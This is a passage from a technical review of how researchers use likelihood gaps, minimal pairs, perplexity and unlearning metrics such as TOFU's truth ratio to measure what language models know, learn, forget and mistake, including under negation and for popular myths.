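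False birthplaces and dates resemble the unlikely events, because the meaning of "born" doesn't rule out Vienna. The 96% is therefore a poor guide to how well likelihoods will separate true facts from false ones, and the 78% is probably a better one.

Across all the sentences in the paper, the scores of plausible and implausible ones overlapped heavily. The two scores within a pair had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence. If both sets of scores have the same spread, these correlations make the paired effect size $d_z$ 1.1 to 3.2 times as large as Cohen's d. People's ratings of the two sentences in a pair were not positively correlated, because common words do not make a sentence seem more plausible to them.

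### Facts that become harder to retrieve after instruction training

Instruction training may leave a fact in the model but make the model less likely to produce it. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions in a competition to extract facts without looking anything up. In a preliminary test, they asked for the areas of 100 places, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

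The first four columns of numbers below show percentages of places. The base models completed a sentence, while the trained models answered in a chat. The last column shows the drop in the competition score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only the model's weights changed.

| Model | Base: most frequent answer correct | Trained: most frequent answer correct | Base: correct at least once | Trained: correct at least once | Loss in full system |
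|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 95 | 69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 84 | 47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 82 | 77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 90 | 87 | 0.016 |

The trained Gemma 3 27B got 58% of the areas right when given the same sentence to complete as the base model. This was about the same as in the chat, so the chat format did not cause its lower accuracy. In the competition, the base version scored 0.684, and the trained version scored 0.568 with more elaborate prompts and checks.

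The size of the loss depends on how a developer trained the model, and four pairs are too few to tell how common large losses are. Khalil and Mourad also picked the best wording for each model using the same 100 places, so the percentages are a little too high.

They interpret the result for Gemma 3 27B as the model having forgotten facts, but sampling alone cannot show that. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from 12 samples 54% of the time, so the correct area may only have become less likely. Comparing the likelihoods of true and false areas would help to settle the question, but they did not do this. If the trained model still gave the true area a much higher likelihood than a false one of similar size, it would still contain the information. If there were no gap, forgetting would be the better explanation.

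### Recognising an answer before producing it

Models can often confirm a fact that they cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference arises by teaching models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They wrote 150 facts with ten paraphrases each and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to supply the answer, to confirm the correct answer and to reject a wrong one.

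Every model family learned to verify facts before it learned to generate them. For a while, a model's accuracy could be well above chance at verification and near zero at generation. More training usually closed this gap, though in the smaller Phi-4 model generation never caught up with verification. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation accuracy fell sharply, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher value.

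They found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer their companies' newest models, about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify the most obscure results, could verify but not generate somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. The years for which they could do both began earlier for stock prices than for basketball scores, and they could not do both for lottery numbers in any year.

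Guessing works more often in verification than in generation, because a yes-or-no question has two possible answers and an open question has thousands. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common answer. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, a model that agrees with every suggestion is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts.

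A minimal pair has the same advantage as verification, since the true statement only has to be more likely than one alternative. A likelihood gap will therefore probably appear before a model can generate the answer, although the study graded written replies and did not test this. Prompted verification is not always reliable. When Khalil and Mourad checked candidate answers with a yes-or-no question, the AUC was 0.931 for award winners but 0.450, worse than guessing, for countries that share a border, even though their systems could list those countries almost perfectly.

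After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact by rewriting the training sentences with a new answer, the models generated only the new answer but, when asked, confirmed both the new one and the old one. A likelihood test that compares only these two answers would show which is more likely, but not whether the old one still has an unusually high likelihood. Adding a third answer that was never correct would show this.

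### When perplexity did not predict the answers

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, report evidence against using likelihood to judge what a model has learned. They wrote fictional news about 1,000 real people, companies and other subjects, with each story overturning something the models believed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on this news, mixed with real articles, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the changes.

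Li and Goyal measured the perplexity of the articles, which is $e^{-A}$ for an average log-likelihood *A*, so a lower value means better prediction. Perplexity was only slightly lower for articles whose questions the model answered correctly than for those whose questions it answered incorrectly. The figures were 4.66 and 4.71 for Llama with ordinary training, and 2.97 and 2.99 for Mistral. Li and Goyal conclude that perplexity does not indicate how well a model has memorised an update.

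This is a good reason not to use the likelihood of true text alone, but it is weak evidence against minimal pairs, because the study did not score any false versions. The articles are also long, averaging about 660 tokens. The difference between perplexities of 4.66 and 4.71 is 0.011 nats per token, or about 7 nats over a whole article. Two or three sentences about the changed fact could account for all of that, even if the rest of the article were equally predictable in both groups. The articles linked to correct answers had the lower perplexity in all 12 of Li and Goyal's comparisons, though the comparisons use the same articles and are far from independent.

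Davidson and colleagues found something similar during training. As their models went from verifying facts to generating them, the loss (the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed) fell smoothly, so the loss curve showed no sign of the change.

Li and Goyal also report a result that is harder to dismiss: the models still preferred the old facts, even though the new articles had a much lower perplexity than statements of the old facts. When both versions were among the options, Llama chose the new one 5.7% of the time and the old one 83.6%. Part of the difference in perplexity must come from comparing whole articles with single sentences, because the opening words of a text are hard to predict and make up a larger share of a short text. Scoring the old and new statements in the same form would be a fairer test.

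### When a gap predicts a correct answer

To produce the right answer, a model has to give it a higher probability than anything else it might write. In a minimal pair, the true statement only has to be more likely than the false one the researcher chose. The following invented probabilities for four facts show how much these two standards can differ. Each answer is a single token, and both gaps are in nats.

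| Fact | True answer | False answer tested | Most likely wrong answer | Gap in the test | Gap to the most likely wrong answer | Correct in 1,000 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 400 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.60 | 4.6 | −2.5 | 50 |
| C | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.70 | 4.6 | −8.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 400 |

Facts A, B and C have the same gap, but of the three, the model's greedy answer is correct only for A. For B, the correct answer appears in one sample in 20. For C, there is an 82% chance that the correct answer never appears in 1,000 samples, even though the model gives it 100 times the probability of the false answer in the test. The greedy answer is also correct for D, but the gap is tiny because the researcher happened to test the most likely false answer.

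A likelihood gap therefore predicts the generated answer well if the false version is the one the model is most likely to generate. Researchers can find this version by sampling answers first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and adding the most frequent wrong one to the test. A positive gap against an easier alternative is better read as a sign of partial information, which the generated answers for facts B and C would not reveal.

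The prediction also depends on using the same text before the answer. A gap measured after "Marie Curie was born in" may not hold when the model is asked a question in a chat, especially if instruction training has changed the model as much as it changed Gemma 3. Long answers are also harder to predict than short ones, because their probability is split among many wordings.

A model that correctly answers a direct question about a fact may still not use that fact elsewhere. Li and Goyal wrote 60 questions that involved an updated fact without naming its subject. For example, after an update saying that a festival had given up private sponsorship, they asked which events a company still sponsors. They used only updates that both models had identified correctly in the multiple-choice test. The trained models' replies reflected the new fact in at most 3% of cases and the old one in 78% to 85%.

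## Measuring how facts are learned, kept and removed

To find out when a model learns or loses a fact, researchers compare its checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Generated answers can hide gradual changes because each one is either right or wrong. Log-likelihoods can change long before the answer does, as in this invented example.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "Warsaw" | Probability of "Paris" | Greedy answer | Gap (nats) |
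|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 | Paris | −5.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 | Paris | −3.4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Paris | −1.1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Warsaw | 0.7 |

Between checkpoints 1 and 3, the correct answer becomes 100 times as probable, but the model still answers "Paris". Pair accuracy doesn't change either, because the gap stays negative.

Cohen's d is also continuous, but it can rise either because the mean gap widens or because the spread of the scores shrinks. Fine-tuning on text in a uniform style could easily shrink the spread, by making every sentence in that style more predictable. Suppose the mean gap rises from 0.40 to 0.45 nats per token while the standard deviation falls from 1.00 to 0.75. Then d rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Taking logarithms separates the two causes:

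$$\ln\frac{d_2}{d_1} = \ln\frac{\bar{g}_2}{\bar{g}_1} - \ln\frac{s_2}{s_1} = 0.12 + 0.29 = 0.41$$

About 70% of the rise comes from the smaller spread, which is weak evidence of whether the model has learned any facts. Researchers should report the mean gap and the standard deviation at every checkpoint. They can also divide every mean gap by the first checkpoint's standard deviation. Here, the result rises only from 0.40 to 0.45.

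### How a fact enters a model

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts step by step. The models are now old, but few studies have looked so closely. They continued training OLMo, a model with public training data, from checkpoints and added a few passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by Zorgon. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, while others appeared ten times in different wordings or only once. At each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of a short phrase that completed a sentence about the passage.

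The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell again. To measure the forgetting, they calculated how much of the gain remained *t* steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

Here *ℓ* is the log-probability of the phrase, and *t*<sub>before</sub> is the last step before the model saw the passage. If the log-probability rises from −12 to −8 and later falls to −10, *R* is 0.5. In the experiments, *R* fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure, so the model lost about the same share of the gain with each tenfold increase in steps.

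Repeating identical text produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it but usually led to faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the gains were similar. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. A checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

Chang and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn rare facts because the gain from one exposure disappears before the next. If a fact appears often enough, the gains add up until the model can generate it.

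The measurements did not include false versions of the statements. The log-probability of "Zorgon's leadership" could rise partly because training had made the name "Zorgon" more likely in general. Comparing the true sentence with a corrupted one that names another invented leader, whose name appeared equally often in training, would distinguish learning the fact from familiarity with the name.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by calculating a baseline. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested each person's facts in wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The baseline is the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals, so a model can do better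 only by learning something about particular people. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, the baseline would be ln 200, or 5.3 nats.

The models learned in three phases. They quickly reached the baseline, stayed there for a while, and then began to learn about individuals. Doubling the number of people made the middle phase about 75% longer. Although the loss barely changed during this phase, the models were developing the attention patterns they needed to look up a person's attributes. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the middle phase disappeared.

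In the first phase, true statements become more likely even though the model has learned nothing about any particular person. Minimal pairs that swap two people's birthplaces would not show this false progress, because each city's general likelihood cancels out. The mean likelihood gap between the true and swapped statements should stay near zero until the third phase.

### Checking what fine-tuning has taught

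Perplexity, the usual measure of progress in fine-tuning, can improve when a model learns the style of a text but not its facts. The KR-Test benchmark in *Beyond Perplexity* tests whether the model learned the facts in its training text. A stronger model divides the text into self-contained passages and writes several items about each. An item has a short context, a true continuation and a false one. The context indicates the subject without revealing the answer, and the continuations should match in length, syntax and style.

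In one item, the context reports the first finding of the fungus *Geopyxis carbonaria* in Turkey. In the true continuation, its North American range extends "north to Alaska", and in the false one, "only to the southern United States". The two versions of another item differ by a single name, with the origin of "Oldham" given as either "Aldehulme" or "Aldenhume".

A model passes an item if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x^+_t \mid c, x^+_{<t}) > \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x^-_t \mid c, x^-_{<t}), \qquad T = \min(T^+, T^-)$$

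where *c* is the context and *T* is the length of the shorter continuation. The fungus item shows the cost of cutting the longer one. If every word and full stop is one token, the rule compares "north to Alaska." with "only to the southern" and ignores "United States".

The items seem sound. GPT-4o mini chose the right continuation 99.56% of the time when it could read the source passage. Pretrained models without the passage scored close to chance, so the wording contains few clues to the answer. The passages came from Wikipedia, which the pretrained models had probably seen, so their low scores also suggest that many of the facts are obscure.

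The benchmark's main experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. With the same number of trainable parameters, Llama 3.2 1B retained more facts when the matrices were in its feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, than in its attention layers, which move information between positions. Perplexity did not reveal this difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the 1B model before and after training. The paper does not claim that feed-forward layers are better in every model, and it does not test whether the scores predict generated answers.

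KR-Test reports only pair accuracy, but researchers who save the log-probabilities could add the mean gap and d without running the models again.

In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) also looked for a better measure than perplexity. They took sentences from scientific papers, cut each one before a technical term, and recorded where the term ranked among the model's predictions. They preferred ranks to probabilities because instruction training can make a model's predictions more or less extreme without changing their order.

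They then trained Llama 2 7B on 12 scientific fields in turn, starting with those least like artificial intelligence, and tested its knowledge of AI after each. The ranks followed the results of a reference test written by Claude Sonnet 4, while perplexity had no clear relationship to those results. The comparison favours ranks somewhat, because the reference test also asked models to complete sentences and scored them by rank. In a separate comparison of different base models, perplexity agreed well with the reference test.

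Ranking a term also does not always test whether a model knows a fact. One prompt ends with "the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay". A model can complete the phrase "experience replay" without having learned what it means. Adding a false alternative would help only if it were equally natural in the sentence.

*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* used likelihoods to check what a model knew before training. The facts came from maps of 14 small cities. One version replaced place names with codes such as "POI-TRAIN-001425". The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

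| Version | Exact answers (%) | True answer scored higher (%) | Mean pair gap (nats per token) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real names | 8.10 | 71.23 | 3.87 |
| Codes | 2.43 | 58.46 | 0.26 |

The codes serve the same purpose as invented names, so the 58% reflects cues such as the type of answer. This makes it a better baseline than 50% for the later training. The difference between 58% and 71% does not measure only stored knowledge, because a place's real name may also reveal whether it is a school or a restaurant.

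The model then learned the coded facts through full fine-tuning and, separately, through QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. The rank of the matrices that QLoRA adds determines how many parameters they have. For each method, the table uses the checkpoints whose accuracy on reworded questions was closest to 95%.

| Method | Accuracy on reworded questions (%) | Share of performance on unrelated tests kept (%) |
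|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 96.9 |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3 | 89.9 |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6 | 73.3 |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4 | 38.8 |

Methods that taught more new facts mostly did more damage elsewhere, but it is unclear how much of that damage was lost knowledge. By the end of training at rank 64, the score for following instructions was 14.6, compared with 80.2 after full fine-tuning, and the score for general knowledge was 37.6, compared with 72.7. A model that no longer follows instructions may fail a knowledge test even if it still has the facts. Scoring minimal pairs about old facts before and after training would help to distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to follow instructions.

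### Replacing true facts with false ones

Training can also overwrite a fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this with the pair gap between a true answer and a false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 items, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedias. A chosen share of the texts gave the false answer.

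| False share of the texts (%) | Generated answers that were false (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5–9 |
| 50 | 27–33 |
| 90 or 100 | Over 55 |

The additional training text contained only these items, so the left column gives the false share of the training text about each fact during this stage. This is very different from false claims making up 10% of a general training set.

False answers replaced true ones, while the share of answers that matched neither option stayed mostly between 25% and 35%, so the models did not simply become less certain.

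The continuous score shifted more than the answers did. When half the texts were false, most answers that matched either option were still true. But in the model's final layers, the false answer's first token scored on average about 1.5 higher than the true answer's. This difference equals the gap in log-probability, so the false token was typically about 4.5 times as likely. The gap varied widely between questions, and the generated answers came from a wider range of prompts, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

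Churina and colleagues report that preferences flipped abruptly after long stable periods. Some of this abruptness may come from recording only which answer scored higher. If the gap between the two answers' log-likelihoods falls steadily from 4 nats to −4, the preferred answer changes only once, when the gap crosses zero. Plotting the mean gap at each checkpoint would show whether it also changed suddenly.

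They also copied internal activity from the original model into the retrained one. Doing this in late layers restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This result helps locate the change, but it does not show that the retrained model still contained the true fact, because the copied activity came from the original model.

### Testing whether a fact is gone

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen particular information, for example to protect someone's privacy. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors, try to make it forget some of them, and compare it with a reference model trained only on the rest.

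The comparison uses the truth ratio, which is closely related to the pair gap:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *ã* is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the *â*ᵢ are *k* false versions of it, and the vertical bars give lengths in tokens. If the paraphrase has an average log-likelihood of −2.0 per token and two false versions have −2.5 and −3.0, the ratio is 0.49. A value below 1 means the model assigns the true answer a higher per-token likelihood than it assigns the false versions on average. With a single false version, the logarithm of the ratio is the pair gap with its sign reversed.

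A successfully unlearned model should have the same truth ratios as the reference model, though these ratios need not be 1. An unusually low likelihood for the true answer suggests that the method has suppressed the answer instead of removing it.

TOFU compares the two models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds *D*, the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions, and converts it to a p-value called forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart. For *n* questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

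$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Like other p-values, forget quality depends heavily on the sample size. If *D* is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.0000002 with 400. Reporting *D* as well would make results from tests of different sizes easier to compare. The test also doesn't pair the ratios by question, so two models can have matching distributions but favour the true answer on different questions.

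Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a more serious criticism in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They used a simple unlearning method to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, given as a base-10 logarithm, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited answers it was supposed to have forgotten, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

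The failure had been hidden because the truth ratio used paraphrased answers. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, forget quality fell to −31.05. This figure is puzzling, because 1% of TOFU is 40 questions, and an exact test on two sets of 40 values cannot give a result below about −22.7. They may have counted several values per question. Even without this figure, the recited answers are convincing evidence of the failure.

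Their alternative, FADE, samples answers from the unlearned model and the reference model, then measures the probability each assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the reference model than it was before unlearning.

Other researchers have tested the measures themselves. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models on text containing the TOFU facts and 30 on similar text without them, since a good measure should separate the two groups. The researchers also checked whether each measure's results hold after further changes to the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows their recommendation to combine a revised truth ratio with three other measures.

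*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended this evaluation to 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. The table shows four of the measures. The AUC shows how well a measure separates models trained with the facts from models trained without them. In the last two columns, 1 is the best possible score.

| Measure | AUC | Stability when weights are rounded | Stability under relearning |
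|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |

The AUCs are good evidence for using false alternatives. A true answer's probability relative to false answers separated the two groups much better than its probability alone. Only the Unlearning Depth Score, which Lee and colleagues proposed, separated them better still. It copies the unlearned model's internal activity into the original model and measures how much this lowers the log-probability of the fact's key words.

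The truth ratio did badly on relearning. In this test, the researchers trained both the unlearned model and the reference model on the forgotten facts for one pass and compared the changes in their scores:

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{reference}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{reference}}|}$$

If both scores move in the same direction, a result of 0.234 means that one moved about 7.5 times as far as the other. So a model whose truth ratio shows no trace of the facts may still respond to new training quite differently from one that was never trained on them. The truth ratio is therefore much better at detecting that a model has been trained on a set of facts than at confirming that they have been removed.

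### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Training a model only on old text gives the same kind of reference without any unlearning. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

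Both teams tested whether their models' surprisal, measured in bits per byte, was higher for later events. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's surprisal began to rise for events shortly before its cutoff, perhaps because few books about the most recent events had appeared by 1913.

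When a model assigns a low probability to a description of an event, the score does not show whether the event or the wording was unexpected. A description of a satellite launch contains words that were rare or had other meanings in 1913, and a model could assign them a low probability even if it had learned about the event. Style also affects accuracy. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

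Comparing each event with a corrupted version would avoid both problems. For example, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959. Swapping the years gives two false statements with the same words and dates as the true ones. For events before the cutoff, the true statements should be more likely on average than the false ones if the model has learned the history. For later events, the average gap should be close to zero, except for dates people could already predict, such as the return of Halley's Comet in 1986.

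Pairs of true and corrupted statements could also detect modern text that has leaked into the training data. The recall test that Luo and colleagues used detects leaks poorly because the models recall so little. The better of TypewriterLM's two instruction-trained versions gave a correct account and date for only 6.2% of events before 1914, and for about one of 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events as rarely as older ones, that one correct answer would imply about 16 leaked events. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of series that had begun before 1913.

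Talkie gave no fully correct answers about 1,025 events after its cutoff, yet Levine and colleagues report that it has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also trained a model with the same design on modern web text. Running the pairs of true and corrupted statements on both models would show which events are too obscure for a model of this size. A zero gap in Talkie on the remaining events would then be better evidence of a clean cutoff.

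## When likelihood and truth come apart

A model can give a false statement a higher likelihood than the true one despite having stored the fact, or favour the true statement without having stored it. Researchers know of several situations that cause one of these errors, and most have a partial remedy.

### Negated statements

The relationship between truth and likelihood can reverse when statements contain "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured this in LLaMA-2-70B, using simple statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. The table shows the correlation *r* between a statement's log-probability and its truth. The last column converts it to Cohen's d with the following formula, which holds if half the statements are true:

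$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

| Statements | Correlation | Equivalent d |
|---|---:|---:|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 | −1.6 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 | −3.9 |

Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models were very likely to know, which helps explain the very large values for affirmative statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Ordinary writing contains few examples that would correct this, because people rarely write sentences such as "Paris is not in Peru".

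In the Curie example, suppose that adding "not" lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises that of "Vienna" from 0.004 to 0.006. The true statement is now "Marie Curie was not born in Vienna", but its log-likelihood is 2.8 nats lower than that of "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw". The model makes this error only because it associates Curie with Warsaw, so the negative gap is not a sign that it is ignorant of her birthplace.

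Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. For each prompt, they checked which of two candidate words the model scored higher. The models scored the correct word higher on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%. One typical failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

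The models did respond to the negation, though. For 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding it moved the scores in the right direction:

$$\log\frac{P(y_- \mid \text{negated})}{P(y_+ \mid \text{negated})} > \log\frac{P(y_- \mid \text{positive})}{P(y_+ \mid \text{positive})}$$

Here *y*₊ is the correct word for the positive prompt and *y*₋ the correct word for the negated one. The invented Curie numbers also pass this test because the log ratio of "Vienna" to "Warsaw" rises from −3.9 to −2.8.

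Zhou and colleagues trace the failures to attention layers in the second half of the network, which promote words associated with the subject even when the sentence contains "not". When they blocked these layers from drawing on most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever starting layer worked best for each model.

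The same weakness affects generated answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the version without "not", it sometimes repeated that answer to the negated question. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40%, and the range across all eight models was 37% to 71%. Some of these repeated answers may come from models treating such an odd question as a typing error.

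The open-weight models repeated the original answer more often when its log-probability was higher. If the same holds for whole statements, the gaps for negated pairs will be most misleading for the facts that a model has stored best.

The simplest remedy is to keep both statements affirmative, as Vicidomini advises. If the test must include negation, researchers can use the change in the log ratio, as Zhou and colleagues did. Researchers should also report affirmative and negated pairs separately, because positive and negative gaps cancel when pooled.

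### Popular falsehoods

A widely repeated misconception can be likelier than the truth even in an affirmative sentence, as Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors suggest.

The best-known test of this problem is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues note that this is expected if the false answers come from the training text, since larger models imitate that text more closely.

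More recent models do well on at least some misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8% of the myths it tested. Llama 3.3 70B endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%, while the two figures for humans were 51% and 63%. The models' endorsement rates varied considerably with the wording of the prompt and were highest when the prompt expressed belief in the myths.

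These are answers to prompts, so they do not show whether the myths have become less likely as text. A model trained to answer questions accurately could still assign a familiar myth a high likelihood. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were more likely to classify a statement as "not false" when its estimated frequency was higher. This is only a correlation from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that familiarity can influence models' judgements as well as the likelihoods they assign.

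Even accurate writing can make a false sentence more common. An article debunking the idea that bats are blind will probably contain the words "bats are blind". A model can learn that these words often follow "it is a myth that", but a test that scores the sentence alone leaves out this context.

A mixed test set can hide cases where a model assigns a higher likelihood to a misconception than to the truth. If 900 ordinary facts have a mean gap of 0.40 nats per token and 100 misconceptions have a mean gap of −0.40, the overall mean is still 0.32. Researchers should therefore score misconceptions separately. If a model assigns a higher likelihood to a myth than to its correction but rejects the myth when asked, it has probably stored both.

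### Guesses based on names

The opposite error occurs when a model assigns a higher likelihood to the true statement than to the corrupted one without knowing the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored where Lindgren was born, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden.

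A cue like this can produce a large gap. Suppose a model relies entirely on names, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the country that a name suggests and 0.01 to the other country in the pair. The gap is ln 80, or 4.4 nats, which is more than the 3.9 nats between Warsaw and Vienna in the Curie example. If names suggest the true country for 90% of the people in a test set and the false one for the rest, pair accuracy is 90%, the mean gap is 3.5 nats and the paired effect size $d_z$ is 1.3, even though the model has stored nothing about any of these people.

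Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to separate such guesses from recall. It asks three questions about each prediction:

1. Is it a fact at all? A place name after "was born in" counts, but a word such as "the" does not.
2. Is it stable? The same answer has to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question.
3. Could a cue explain it? PRISM looks for words shared by the subject and the answer, for names that suggest the answer, and for answers that the template favours whoever the subject is. It also uses Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact.

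They applied these checks to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. The model had probably relied on a cue for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

Asking a question in several wordings can expose a random guess, but it may not expose a guess based on a name. When Saynova and colleagues used invented names, they still collected answers that matched a cue and stayed stable across wordings. These answers covered 1,868 combinations of subject, relation and answer for GPT-2 XL and 2,062 for Llama 2 13B.

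The network's internal activity helps distinguish recall from guessing. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought the prediction back. A small classifier used these measurements to identify whether a prediction was recall, a cue-based guess, an unstable guess or ordinary text. Its accuracy was 72% to 78%, compared with 25% for chance.

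The invented names and same-region false answers described earlier solve much of this problem for likelihood tests. A test can also include people whose names suggest the wrong country. If the true country still scores higher for these people, their names cannot be the reason.

### What an average can hide

Averaging over many tokens can conceal a serious error. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Since perplexity depends only on the average log-likelihood *A*, the result applies to that too. The argument goes as follows:

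1. Suppose the model copies a certain long string correctly and confidently, however far the string continues.
2. Change one bit of that string. An earlier theorem about a broad class of Transformers, the usual design for language models, shows that a change to a small enough share of the input hardly alters the output probabilities, provided the last symbol stays the same.
3. The model therefore still produces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.
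4. That one mistake adds a limited penalty, and dividing it by the length of the string makes it vanish as the string grows.

If each correct bit costs *ℓ* nats and the wrong one costs *L*, the average cost for a string of *N* bits is

$$-A = \frac{(N-1)\,\ell + L}{N}$$

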